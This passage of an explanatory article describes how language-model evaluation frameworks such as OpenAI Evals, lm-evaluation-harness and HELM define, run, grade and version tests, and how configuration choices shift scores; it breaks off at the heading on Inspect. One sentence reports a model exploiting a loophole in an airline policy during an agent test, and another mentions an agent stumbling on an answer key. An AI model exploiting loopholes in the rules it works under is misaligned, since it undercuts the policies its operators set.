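# Evaluation frameworks for language models: how they define, run and repeat behavioural tests, and what their scores can say about changes inside a model

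## What an evaluation framework is and what it measures

An evaluation framework is software that gives a language model a fixed set of test questions, grades the answers by a stated rule and records the run so that others can repeat it. Researchers use these frameworks to compare models, and developers use them to check whether a new version does a task better or worse than the old one. Widely used open-source frameworks include EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness (2020), Stanford's HELM (2022), OpenAI Evals (2023) and Inspect (2024), from a British government institute.

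An evaluation framework usually produces a percentage that depends on both the model and the test settings. Much of the trouble with these scores arises because they look like properties of the model alone.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text. A short common word is usually one token, a rare word several. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, write as

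$$P(x_n \mid x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}).$$

To produce text, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again, repeating these steps until it reaches an end marker or a length limit.

The raw output of the model is one number $z_k$ for each token $k$, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, $T$, enters at this step:

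$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.67 at $T=1$, 0.87 at $T=0.5$ and 0.51 at $T=2$. A higher temperature therefore makes the draw more random. As $T$ approaches zero, the most probable token takes nearly all the probability, and software implements "temperature 0" by always picking that token. At ordinary temperatures, a model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, even though neither the model nor the question has changed.

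A framework can also avoid sampling by using log-likelihood scoring. It supplies several possible answers, computes the probability the model assigns to each, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. In free-form scoring, the model generates text and the framework grades it.

### The five parts of a framework

One defined test, with its questions, its way of prompting and its grading rule, is a task; OpenAI calls it an eval. Every framework has five parts, and the data of a task pass through them in this order:

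1. The samples. Each is one test item, usually a question with a reference answer. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that many developers report, has samples from 57 subjects.
2. Prompt construction. A template turns the sample into the exact string that the model receives, including any instructions, worked examples and answer options, and every space and line break.
3. The connection to the model. The framework sends the string to a company's API, or to an inference engine (the software that loads a model's weights and computes its output), together with settings such as temperature and maximum length. Text or probabilities come back.
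4. The grader. A rule, a program or a second model marks the answer.
5. The record. The framework stores the settings, the prompts, the raw outputs and the marks. Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the outputs as well as the scores, because others can then recalculate a score under a different grading rule without paying to run the model again, even after a company has withdrawn it.

The frameworks divide this sequence differently. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which introduced HELM, defines a run by a scenario, an adaptation method and a metric. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, a task consists of datasets, solvers and scorers. In lm-evaluation-harness, the task holds the data, the prompt and the scoring rules, and a separate component holds the model.

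### Two meanings of "harness"

The word "harness" has two meanings in writing about these tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering post of January 2026, defines both. An evaluation harness is the infrastructure that runs tests from end to end. It supplies instructions and tools, records the steps, grades the outputs and adds up the results. An agent harness, also called a "scaffold", is the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs and organising its calls to tools.

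The terms "harness" and "scaffold" have no settled meaning. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) was prompted by a machine-learning conference where one of its writers heard many explanations of the two words but no common one. It defines the scaffolding as what the model works from, such as its system prompt and tool descriptions, and the harness as the loop that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and determines when to stop. It also notes that products such as Claude Code use "harness" for everything around the model, and that an "eval harness" runs a fixed set of scenarios and records the results. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* uses "harness" in its title for the software around a coding agent, but its text advises against setting up a complex "evaluation harness" on the first day.

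To avoid ambiguity, the software that runs tests can be called an "evaluation framework", and the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns can be called a "scaffold". Many tests involve both, since a framework can test a model that runs inside a scaffold. As Anthropic points out, the score then measures the model and the scaffold together. "Task" is also ambiguous. Anthropic uses it for a single test item, so what it calls a hundred tasks may be what others call one task with a hundred samples.

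### The score, and what it depends on

For a model $M$ and a configuration $c$, the usual score is an average:

$$s(M,c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(y_i, r_i).$$

Each of the $n$ samples has a reference answer, $r_i$ for sample $i$, and $y_i$ is the answer $M$ gives to that sample under $c$. The grader $g$ compares the two and returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, though some graders also return values in between. The configuration covers every choice around the model that can affect the result, including the prompt wording, worked examples, temperature, answer length limit and the grader itself.

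An invented four-question test shows how much $c$ matters. The model stays the same, but the prompt is either the bare question or the question plus an instruction to be brief. To be marked correct, an answer must match the reference character for character under one grader, but only has to contain it, ignoring capitals, under the other.

| Question (reference) | Answer to the bare question | Exact match | Contains reference | Answer when told to be brief | Exact match |
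|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia (Canberra) | Canberra | 1 | 1 | Canberra | 1 |
| 7 × 8 (56) | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 1 | 56 | 1 |
| Gas that plants take in for photosynthesis (carbon dioxide) | Carbon dioxide | 0 | 1 | Carbon dioxide | 0 |
| Year the Berlin Wall fell (1989) | The Wall fell in 1990, after the protests of 1989. | 0 | 1 | 1990 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.25 | 1.00 | | 0.50 |

The same model scores 25%, 100% or 50%, depending on the configuration. A human reader would give it 75%. Exact matching marks answers wrong for a capital letter or for being a full sentence, and the lenient grader accepts a wrong date because the right one appears in the same line. This test could easily be repaired by hand, but with thousands of samples nobody reads every answer, and such errors stay in the score until someone looks for them.

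### Three things that "reproducible" can mean

When people call a score reproducible they may have any of three claims in mind.

The narrowest kind of repeatability is exact repetition, in which the same code, model and settings give the same output on every sample. It fails if the temperature is above zero and the software doesn't fix the random draw, or if a company replaces the model behind its API without saying so. Exact repetition helps find bugs, but it gives no reason to trust the settings.

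A stronger claim is that an independent implementation, written from the test's description, gives the same score. Stanford CRFM, which maintains HELM, compared its own MMLU results with the published ones in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024). The two scores were close for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, at 79.5% and 79.3%, but for Mistral 7B the published score was 60.1% and HELM's was 56.6%. Gaps of this size can have simple causes, such as how the scores are averaged. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over all MMLU questions gives a result several percentage points different from averaging within each of the 57 subjects and then across subjects, and that papers often don't report which method they used.

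For research, the most important claim is that the conclusion holds under other reasonable configurations. Biderman and colleagues tested five models on the Challenge part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, with two common styles of prompt. In the "cloze" style, the prompt contains only the question, and the framework compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. In the other style, borrowed from MMLU, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the framework compares the probabilities of the letters. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the cloze style and 72.4% with letters, while Llama-2-7B scored 43.5% and 42.8%. Mistral-7B did better in both styles, but the size of its lead depended on the style, at 6.6 points with cloze prompts and 29.6 with letters.

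None of the three guarantees that a score is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. On the easier part of ARC, Biderman and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, scored 72.4% in the cloze style but 26.5% with letters, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. From the model's outputs, they concluded that it was failing to follow the letter format. A laboratory that ran only the letter version would be wrong to infer that the model knew no school science, even if it got 26.5% every time. Graders of agents can also produce invalid scores. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result.

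### Changes made inside the model

Researchers can also keep the test fixed and change the model. An internal intervention is a change to a model's activations or weights, made to alter or explain its behaviour. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and the activations are the numbers it computes from them, layer by layer, as it processes a particular text. Two common interventions are steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations, and ablation, which removes or neutralises a component or direction. To measure the effect, a researcher runs the same task on the original model $M$ and the changed model $M'$ and reports $s(M',c) - s(M,c)$. Keeping $c$ the same makes the comparison fair, but the difference still depends on which $c$ the researcher chose. Suppose an intervention on the model in the four-question test only made it answer in full sentences. Under the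 brief prompt with exact matching, its score would drop from 50% to zero, even though the content of its answers would be the same.

### Why people built these frameworks

EleutherAI, a non-profit research laboratory, began lm-evaluation-harness in 2020. According to its *Evaluating LLMs*, small implementation details often determine a score, papers often lacked the code or detail needed to repeat their tests, and scores from one codebase could not be expected to match those from another. To address these problems, EleutherAI ran every model on the same inputs through the same code and gave each task a version number.

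Liang and colleagues found in 2022 that developers had also been choosing different tests. The papers that introduced two major models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no dataset in common. On average, earlier work had covered 17.9% of the 16 core scenarios that HELM uses. Where datasets did overlap, some groups had trained their model further on the test's own training examples, while others had only prompted it. Changing only the details of the prompting could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%. HELM tested 30 models on the core scenarios with the same prompts and raised the coverage to 96.0%. This took 4,939 runs, about 19,500 hours of GPU time and $38,001 in API fees, which helps to explain why authors had preferred to copy numbers from one another's papers. Biderman and colleagues recount that the developers of the first Llama model had to copy the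 scores of Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla from the original reports, because neither model was open to outsiders.

OpenAI designed its *Evals* framework for something closer to software testing. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to January 2023, and OpenAI released it that March together with GPT-4. An early README describes a framework for evaluating OpenAI's own models, with which users could compare performance across datasets and models. OpenAI later widened it to systems that have a language model as one component. The README, of which the software company Spice AI hosts a copy, warns that without evals it is hard to understand how different model versions might affect a user's use case. Comparability between published papers was at most a by-product. OpenAI also sells access to a separate hosted product called Evals. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*,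 existing evals on that product become read-only on 31 October 2026, and the product shuts down on 30 November.

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect in 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. Inspect consists of building blocks, such as agents and tools, that evaluators can recombine, and it includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations that run on any model. Evaluators can therefore run the same test on models from competing companies without rewriting it.

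Shared software did not by itself make scores comparable. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reports that in 2023 readers noticed a significant difference between the LLaMA models' MMLU scores on a public leaderboard, which ran on lm-evaluation-harness, and those in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face staff compared three implementations of MMLU, which were EleutherAI's, HELM's and the original code. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain EleutherAI's, report that the scores differed widely and that even the ranking of the models changed. At least three different tests were using the same set of questions under the name "MMLU". Many authors now report the framework and its version along with the score, which tells readers which test they ran.

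## How OpenAI Evals defines and runs a test

OpenAI Evals consists of a public registry of ready-made tests and a command-line program that runs them. To add a test, which OpenAI calls an "eval", a contributor writes a file of samples and a short configuration entry that selects one of the framework's grading methods. This takes no programming unless the test needs a method the framework lacks.

*Getting Started with OpenAI Evals* walks through spider-sql, a test in which a model turns English questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. The test has 194 questions, the first ten for each database in the test set of Spider, a human-labelled dataset from 2018. OpenAI ran it in March 2024 on gpt-3.5-turbo, which is now long out of date, but the run is a useful example because OpenAI printed much of the record, including every answer that the grader rejected.

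### The samples

The samples file is in JSONL, a text format with one JSON record on each line. Every record needs a field called "input", which holds the prompt. According to Spice AI's copy of OpenAI's guide to building evals, this can be a plain string, though OpenAI prefers a list of chat messages. For the simpler grading methods the record also needs "ideal", which holds the reference answer or a list of acceptable ones. A minimal sample could look like this:

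```json
{"input": "What is the capital of Australia? Reply with one word.", "ideal": "Canberra"}
```

In spider-sql, the input contains an instruction, a list of the database's tables and columns, and a question, such as how many countries exist. The reference answer is an SQL query. The instruction is stored in the data file as part of the sample, so editing one word of it changes the test. The illustrative sample in OpenAI's walk-through asks for SQL that fits "the previous question-answer pairs", although there are none. The prompts in the log of the actual run instead ask the model to be creative and to use only the listed tables, so anyone who copied the tutorial's prompt would be running a slightly different test.

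The walk-through also suggests using GPT-4 to write samples, and shows five that it produced about a database of cars. They contain only three different queries, because two appear twice. According to the database's description, one of the repeated queries, for the average horsepower of American cars, is wrong because it matches a car's identification number with a manufacturer's. A model that wrote the correct query would disagree with the reference answer. The script that converts the five into samples doesn't check them. They didn't affect this run, which used the registry's existing file, but they show how easily a faulty reference answer can enter a test.

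### The registry entry

A second file, in the configuration format YAML, tells the framework what to do with the samples. The entry for spider-sql has these main fields:

| Field | Value | Function |
|---|---|---|
| id | spider-sql.dev.v0 | The full name to which the short name "spider-sql" points |
| class | ModelBasedClassify | The code that runs the test, in this case by passing each answer to a grading model |
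| samples_jsonl | sql/spider_sql.jsonl | The location of the samples |
| modelgraded_spec | sql | The specification of the grading prompt |
| eval_type | cot_classify | An instruction that the grader should reason first and then choose a verdict |

The entry also has a description and a disclaimer. According to the disclaimer, the model gets the database's structure but no worked examples, and might do better with examples, further training or a different layout of the tables. The disclaimer also covers the test's main weakness, which is that a grading model judges the SQL and nothing executes it. The grader may therefore reject a correct query or accept a wrong one. The final report of a run prints only the counts and the score, so anyone who copies the score into a paper has to copy the disclaimer separately from the YAML file.

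A contributor uses the "class" field to choose between two kinds of grading template. The basic templates, Match, Includes and FuzzyMatch, compare the model's text with the reference by a fixed rule. They suit multiple-choice questions and short factual answers. OpenAI's example is a question about the year Barack Obama was first elected president, where the rule only has to look for "2008" in the answer.

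SQL is harder to mark this way, because one question has many correct queries. The same query can also be written with different spacing and capitals, and in the spider-sql run gpt-3.5-turbo sometimes wrapped its answer in formatting marks and sometimes didn't. A model-graded template handles this variation by prompting a model to grade the answer. For spider-sql, the grading prompt contains the original question, the reference query and the model's query, and the grader returns "Correct" or "Incorrect". Ready-made versions include "fact", "closedqa" and "battle", and a contributor can write a new one by supplying a grading prompt in YAML.

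The registry also contains several versions of one test on small subsets of CoQA, a question-answering dataset. OpenAI included them to show how the templates differ. The versions draw their questions from the same source, but each is a separate eval because the grading differs.

### From the command to the score

OpenAI started the run with one line:

```
oaieval gpt-3.5-turbo spider-sql --max_samples 25
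```

The program looked up "spider-sql" in the registry, loaded the samples and sent prompts to the API in ten parallel threads. About 16 seconds later it reported 20 correct answers, 5 incorrect ones and a score of 0.8. The last part of the command limited the run to 25 samples, about an eighth of the test, so each answer counted for four percentage points. The earliest entries in the log are for samples 88, 82 and 25, so these weren't the first 25 samples in the file.

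The log is also a JSONL file. Its first line records the run's specification: the full name of the eval, the grading class and its arguments, the random seed, the sample limit and the exact command. The second line has the final report. After that, the log lists 75 events, three for each sample: the model's answer, the grader's answer and the resulting mark. A reader can use these events to trace the 0.8 back to individual queries.

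The specification line omits some settings, including the temperature and the framework version. The only model it lists is gpt-3.5-turbo, so that model apparently graded its own SQL, although the same walk-through recommends using a different model as grader, such as GPT-4 for answers from GPT-3.5.

According to Spice AI's copy of the instructions for running evals, each thread times out and restarts after 40 seconds unless the user allows more, which can matter for long prompts and answers. If a run crashes, the user has to restart that eval from the beginning, but a command for running sets of evals can skip those already finished. By default the log goes into a temporary folder, which many computers empty, so anyone who wants to keep the evidence for a score should save the log elsewhere.

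### What the five failures were

OpenAI printed the five rejected queries next to their references. The queries were not executed, but a reader can work out from the SQL when each one would return different results from its reference.

| Question | Reference query | Model's query | Would the results differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many countries are republics? | Counts entries equal to "Republic" | Counts entries containing "Republic" | Yes, if the table lists, say, a "Federal Republic" |
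| Details of the document "Robbin CV" | Reads the table of documents | Also joins the table of templates | No, if the document's template appears there once |
| Professionals who live in Indiana or did more than two treatments | Merges two queries | Uses one query with "or" | No, if each professional has one entry |
| Anguilla's continent | Finds the country by name | Finds it by the code AIA | No, if the table uses the standard country codes |
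| How many airlines are there? | Counts entries | Counts different airline names | No, if each airline has one entry |

Four of the five rejected answers were therefore probably right, in that they would fetch the same data. OpenAI, however, comments that the grader accurately identified the unnecessary join in the "Robbin CV" query and marked it as incorrect. That mark is reasonable if the test is about efficient SQL, but the prompt required only correct SQL.

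The grader also seems to have accepted a wrong answer. One question asked for the name and release year of the song by the youngest singer. The model's query fetched the singer's name instead of the song's, although the table has a separate column for song titles, and the query isn't among the five failures. Marking this answer wrong and the four probable successes right would raise the score from 80% to 92%. That figure assumes that the other 19 accepted answers were correct, but the walk-through reviews only the failures.

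Spider-sql was already a model-graded eval, yet OpenAI concludes that failures of this type suggest a need for such evals. Running both queries on a database and comparing the results would be a more direct remedy, although different queries can return the same results by chance on a particular set of data.

### Meta-evals

For model-graded tests, OpenAI has a more systematic way of finding such errors. People read a set of answers and label each with the verdict that the grader should give. A second eval, called a meta-eval, then has the grader mark the same answers and reports how often it agrees with the labels. If $h_i$ is the human verdict on answer $i$ and $v_i$ is the grader's, the accuracy is

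$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[v_i = h_i],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 when the two verdicts are the same and as 0 otherwise.

Spice AI's copy of the building guide illustrates this with a test about jokes about fruit. The samples file stores human labels in an extra field, "choice". The ordinary eval, joke-fruits, does not use that field, but joke-fruits-meta uses it to print a "metascore", which should be close to 1.0 for a good grader. OpenAI recommends including these labels in every contributed model-graded eval.

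Like an ordinary score, a metascore depends on its configuration, which consists of the grading model, the grading prompt and the collection of answers. A user who changes the grading model needs to run the meta-eval again. A grader can also get a high metascore without catching any errors. If 80 of 100 labelled answers are correct, a grader that accepts every answer gets a metascore of 0.8. The labelled answers should therefore include many wrong ones, preferably of the kind that the tested models produce. In spider-sql, these would include queries that run without an error but fetch the wrong column.

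### Putting something else where the model stands

The first argument of the oaieval command names a completion function. Spice AI's *The Completion Function Protocol* defines this as any code that accepts the prompt of one sample and returns a list of texts, usually only one. When a user types a model name such as "gpt-3.5-turbo", the framework creates a completion function that passes the prompt to that model on OpenAI's API. A user can register a different function under another name and run the same tests on it.

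The programming blog Thought Eddies (2024) tested Anthropic's Claude through OpenAI's framework with a completion function, a short script that its writer called quick and dirty. The script separates the system message from the rest of the prompt and removes blank space from both ends of Claude's answer before grading. Both steps could affect a score. Under exact matching, for example, a stray line break can determine whether an answer passes. The completion function is therefore part of the configuration, even when it appears only to connect a model to a test.

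The function can also contain a whole system. An older OpenAI README lists prompt chains, where the output of one model call goes into the next, and agents that use tools. A tutorial on OpenAI Evals registers three functions built on the model gpt-4o-mini. One makes the model reason in steps before it answers, one first retrieves passages from a file about presidents, and one does both. Running the same eval on all three and on the model alone shows how much each addition changes the score while the model and the questions stay the same. A researcher who had altered a model's activations could put the altered model behind the same interface and compare it with the original.

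A completion function returns only text, so the interface doesn't carry the token probabilities that log-likelihood scoring needs or the steps an agent took. A basic template can check whether an agent's final answer contains "2008", but not whether the agent found the year in a reliable source, guessed it or came across the answer key.

### Names and versions

An eval's full name has three parts, separated by dots. In spider-sql.dev.v0, "spider-sql" is the base name, "dev" is the split (the portion of the data in use), and "v0" is the version. The base name groups evals whose scores are comparable. The version can be any text, though OpenAI advises against putting a dot in it.

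According to the building guide, running the same eval name on the same model should give similar results, so that others can reproduce them. Anyone who changes an eval should therefore raise its version. If someone corrects ten reference queries in spider-sql, for example, the corrected test becomes spider-sql.dev.v1, and the short name can point to it from then on. Two people who type the same command a year apart might then run different tests, but the full names in their logs would show the difference. Readers of a paper that reports only "spider-sql" can't tell which version was run.

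The guide describes no automatic check that an edited eval has a new version, so accurate versioning depends on the eval author's discipline. The registry entry gives the location of the samples but no fingerprint of their contents, so an author can correct the file and leave "v0" in place. The grading prompt is in another file, which more than one eval can use, and a small improvement to its wording could change the scores of spider-sql without any edit to spider-sql's own entry. The completion functions in the tutorial have no version in their names, so someone could change the number of retrieved passages and the log would still show the same name.

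The word "similar" is also ambiguous. On a 25-sample run, one different answer changes the score by four points, and the guide doesn't specify whether that counts as similar. It doesn't explain how scores from v0 and v1 relate either. The two versions share a base name, so their scores should be comparable, but the author raised the version number because the test had changed.

Git, the version-control system OpenAI uses for the repository, can close most of these gaps. It gives every saved state of the files an identifier, and a researcher who reports that identifier with the eval name identifies which samples, grading prompt and framework code were used. The specification line in OpenAI's example doesn't include the identifier, so the researcher has to record it separately. The sample files are in a separate store for large files, and a fresh copy of the repository contains only pointers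 to them until the user downloads the data, according to the README on OpenAI's package page.

### The repository and the hosted platform

Everything described so far applies to the open-source repository. OpenAI also offered a hosted platform of the same name through its website and API, and the repository's walk-through now opens with a note recommending the hosted product instead.

The platform kept the prompt separate from the eval, whereas in the repository the prompt is normally part of the samples. OpenAI's guide to the platform uses the example of a model that sorts requests for computer support into "Hardware", "Software" and "Other". The eval consists of a description of the data fields and a list of graders, here one that requires an exact match with a human label. The user supplies the prompt, the model and its settings only when starting a run. Two runs of one hosted eval can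 therefore use different prompts, which suited developers who wanted to try several prompts on the same data. But an eval's identifier didn't fix the wording the model received, so a reader had to look at the settings of each run.

The service stored evals, runs and uploaded data under its own identifiers and displayed results in a dashboard. Users could also test models from other companies or connect their own, as OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* describes. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (October 2025), which presented a set of tools for building agents, listed "manual eval pipelines" among the burdens that developers had faced until then.

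OpenAI announced on 3 June 2026 that the platform would become read-only on 31 October and shut down on 30 November. The notice in OpenAI's list of deprecations also covers the graders documented for these evals. A related service that stored reusable prompts has the same shutdown date, so teams that used both will need to move their prompts as well as their tests.

It is unconfirmed whether the shutdown took place on the planned day. On 24 November 2026, the platform's guide still described it as scheduled. OpenAI's developer forum had a thread with a shutdown checklist from 30 October, and by 23 November no thread title there announced a postponement.

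The closure doesn't apply to the repository, but it shows few signs of active development. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed its last change as 18 December 2024 and showed that OpenAI had not archived it (made it read-only). Star History's weekly figures of 22 November 2026 showed no new changes and about 19,800 users who had marked it as a favourite. The repository could have changed between those two readings. The installable package was still available in November 2026, as version 3.0.1.post1. According to the repository's README, OpenAI invites new model-graded evals but doesn't accept any with custom code.

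According to the README, contributors release their test data and grading logic under the MIT licence, and OpenAI reserves the right to use the data to improve its products. For a time, OpenAI also gave early access to GPT-4 to people whose evals it accepted. The registry thus serves partly as a source of material for improving models, so a later model's high score on it may partly reflect that use.

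### Moving a test to Promptfoo

OpenAI recommends that users of the hosted platform move to Promptfoo, an open-source program that keeps each test in a configuration file. OpenAI (2026) published a migration guide, *Moving from OpenAI Evals to Promptfoo*, on the day of the announcement. To follow it, users rebuild their evals by hand by writing the prompts, choice of model, test cases and grading rules into a new file, then run it and inspect the results. The suggested command switches off Promptfoo's cache so that the model generates new answers. Evals that involve tools, agents or a user's own model connection may need more work.

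An earlier version of the guide mentioned a way to export an eval as a ready-to-run Promptfoo configuration. In *Deprecation notice* on the developer forum, cboisen reported being unable to find it. The existing export button produced a JSONL file, and another participant explained that such a file contains only the results of a completed run, which aren't enough to rebuild the test. The guide now describes the manual route and says that it doesn't depend on an export feature.

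OpenAI warns that scores based on text similarity may differ between the two systems. It also tells users to validate any grader they have rebuilt, especially one that relies on a model, before using it to decide whether a new version of their product is worse. A rebuilt test is a new configuration, so if a score falls from 85% to 81% after the move, the product may not have changed.

An exported results file can help separate the two explanations if it includes the model's answers. A team can regrade those answers with the rebuilt grader and compare the new marks with the old ones. The answers are fixed, so any difference must come from the grading. Close agreement would show that the team has reproduced the old grader, including any mistakes it made. The team would still need human labels, as in a meta-eval, to find those mistakes.

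A team that had kept its evals as files would have avoided most of this work. It could copy the samples, grading prompt and rules to another computer, compare versions line by line and keep using them after the vendor stopped supporting them. The hosted service provided a dashboard and stored runs automatically, which helps people who don't want to maintain software. But its users depended on OpenAI for access to both the test definition and the program that ran it, and the saved results didn't include the definition.

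However, saving a test's files does not keep the model available. Anyone can still download spider-sql and read how it works, but OpenAI scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026. In the 2024 run, that model apparently both wrote the answers and graded them.

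## How lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect divide the work

OpenAI Evals normally stores the wording of a prompt with the sample and gets only text back from the model. HELM, Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness divide the work differently, so one multiple-choice question can become four requests for probabilities in one framework and a single request for a letter in another.

A question from HellaSwag, a test of common sense about physical situations, shows the difference. The UK AI Security Institute uses this question as an example in its guide to Inspect. The text describes groomers showing how to groom a pet, breaks off after "the person" and offers four endings. In one, the person combs out the animal's hair with a brush, and in another the person "installs" a sleeping pet. The dataset stores the position of the right ending as a number, counted from zero. Suppose this number is 1,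 so the second ending is right.

### lm-evaluation-harness

In lm-evaluation-harness, a task is usually a YAML file that turns each row of a dataset into one or more requests. An independent *lm eval harness guide* reproduces the file for HellaSwag, which includes these lines:

```yaml
task: hellaswag
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "{{query}}"
doc_to_choice: "choices"
doc_to_target: "{{label}}"
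metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

The three "doc_to" lines specify which fields hold the unfinished text, the endings and the position of the correct ending. With the output type "multiple_choice", the framework requests a probability for each ending, as LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture* explains. The pet question therefore becomes four requests, each with the unfinished text and one ending. Each request returns the logarithm of the ending's probability and a yes-or-no value, which is "yes" if the model would have written exactly this ending by always choosing the most probable token.

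This is log-likelihood scoring, and the framework reports both plain accuracy and a version corrected for the length of the endings. The model writes nothing, so it can't lose marks for answering in the wrong format. But unlike a person taking the test, it never receives the four endings together.

lm-evaluation-harness has three basic request types. A `loglikelihood` request measures the probability the model gives to an answer after a prompt, and a multiple-choice task sends one for every option. A `loglikelihood_rolling` request measures the probability of a whole text, such as an encyclopaedia article, to show how well the model predicts it. With a `generate_until` request, the model writes until it produces a stop sequence. The framework can then filter the output, for example by extracting the final number from a worked solution, before comparing it with the reference. If a task runs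 each sample several times, the framework can take a majority vote across each sample's runs before averaging over the samples.

In EleutherAI's terms, a backend is the code that connects a model to these requests. Users can change the backend without editing the task file, but not every backend supports every request. According to EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026), models that run locally on the inference engine vLLM support all three. The backends for OpenAI's chat interface and for Anthropic's models support only generation, because they get no log-probabilities. Researchers therefore can't run the pet question on Claude in its standard form. They would have to rewrite it so that the model writes its answer, which makes it a different test. For such models, EleutherAI recommends reading a few outputs first to confirm that the framework extracts and scores the answers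 as expected.

Changing the backend can also change the output. EleutherAI notes that vLLM's output occasionally differs from that of Hugging Face's transformers library, treats the Hugging Face output as the reference and supplies a script for comparing the two. Another backend loads a model with steering vectors applied, so researchers can run the same task files with and without them.

Stable version 0.4.12 of *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) came out on 11 May 2026. Its release notes list four new backends and many corrections to tasks. In GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a cleaning step had corrupted answers that contained brackets. In RACE, a reading test, the prompt had left out the body of the question. In MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the framework had put the answers to the worked examples in the user's part of the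 conversation when it used a chat layout. Scores from before and after such a correction may differ even when the model is the same.

The release also stops users from turning on a model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons before answering, for tasks that use log-likelihood scoring. This combination used to fail silently. It makes little sense because the framework supplies the answers itself, which leaves the model no room to reason. Log-likelihood scores for reasoning models therefore measure a way of answering that their users rarely see.

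In May 2026, version 0.5 of lm-evaluation-harness was available only as a developer preview, according to EleutherAI's *A framework for evaluating language models*. Existing task files still work in it, but they can be shorter because the new version has ready-made prompt layouts called formats. LM Evaluation Harness' *Migration Guide* shows how to choose a format by adding a suffix to the task name on the command line, so a user can run `my_task@cloze`, `my_task@mcqa` or `my_task@generate` on the same questions without editing the file. This makes it easy to check whether a result depends on the prompt style, as Biderman and colleagues found it did for Mistral-7B on ARC. Anyone who publishes the score will have to include the suffix, because the task name alone no longer identifies the test.

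Each task also has its own version number. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference*, authors should raise it for any breaking change and note the change in the task's README. As in OpenAI Evals, this depends on authors following the rule. An edit to a file that several tasks share can also change a test without changing its version number.

LM Evaluation Harness records much more about a run than the specification line in OpenAI's spider-sql example does. Its *Entry Points* shows that the framework saves the model's name and arguments, the batch size, generation settings passed for the run, four random seeds, the date, a Git identifier and details of the tokenizer and computing environment. On the command line, users have to add `--log_samples` to keep the individual outputs. If a researcher passes in a model that is already loaded in Python, the framework's experiment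 tracker records its source only as "CUSTOM", so they have to document any changes to the model separately.

EleutherAI discourages comparing scores across papers but assumes people will do it anyway. To limit the harm, it gives priority to the procedure that people who train language models already agree on. If they don't agree, it looks for a clear official implementation, and then for agreement among people who evaluate models. Standard tasks in lm-evaluation-harness therefore often follow convention, which helps comparison but doesn't show that the convention measures the ability well.

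The design is most convenient for running many fixed tests on a model whose weights the researcher has. It is awkward for testing agents because none of its request types supports tools or repeated turns. A user would have to build the agent separately and connect it as if it were a model that returns text.

### HELM

HELM separates parts that lm-evaluation-harness keeps together in a task file. A scenario supplies the questions and reference answers, an adapter turns them into prompts, and metrics compute scores from the responses. The HellaSwag scenario, for example, contains the pet question and its endings, and the adapter determines how the prompt presents them.

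Liang and colleagues describe two main ways for an adapter to present a multiple-choice question. With the "separate" method, HELM joins the question to one ending at a time and compares the probabilities, much as lm-evaluation-harness does. With the "joint" method, it puts all the endings into one prompt, labelled with letters, and the model answers with a letter. Since the data and the prompting are separate objects, a researcher can run both methods on one scenario without copying the questions. The metrics are separate too, so HELM can use the same responses to compute both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

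The drawback is that no single file shows what the model received. A reader has to trace the question through the scenario, the adapter and the client, which sends the prompt to the model and can also change it. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, HELM's client for Hugging Face models in version 0.5.6 left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat by default, and version 0.5.7 changed this. The same scenario and adapter could therefore produce different prompts in the two versions.

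Liang and colleagues dealt with this problem by releasing every raw prompt and completion behind their HELM results. HELM's website lets readers go from a score to the individual requests, so for the pet question they can look up the exact prompt, the model's response and the mark. HELM saves the run specification, the requests with their responses and the statistics in separate files, which other researchers can analyse with their own programs.

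HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers keep it running as their time allows, but they won't add features to the software or evaluations to the leaderboards. They still accept widely used models and scenarios, and fixes for significant bugs. They expect the core software to work for an extended period, but warn that scenarios and models may break when outside companies change their APIs or withdraw models. Users should test both before relying on them.

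This makes HELM a risky choice for a new project, and HELM points users who need active support to other frameworks. Its published results are less affected, because the code and leaderboards remain available and a reader can still examine an old model's answers after the company has withdrawn it. But the leaderboards will increasingly describe models that few people use.

### Inspect

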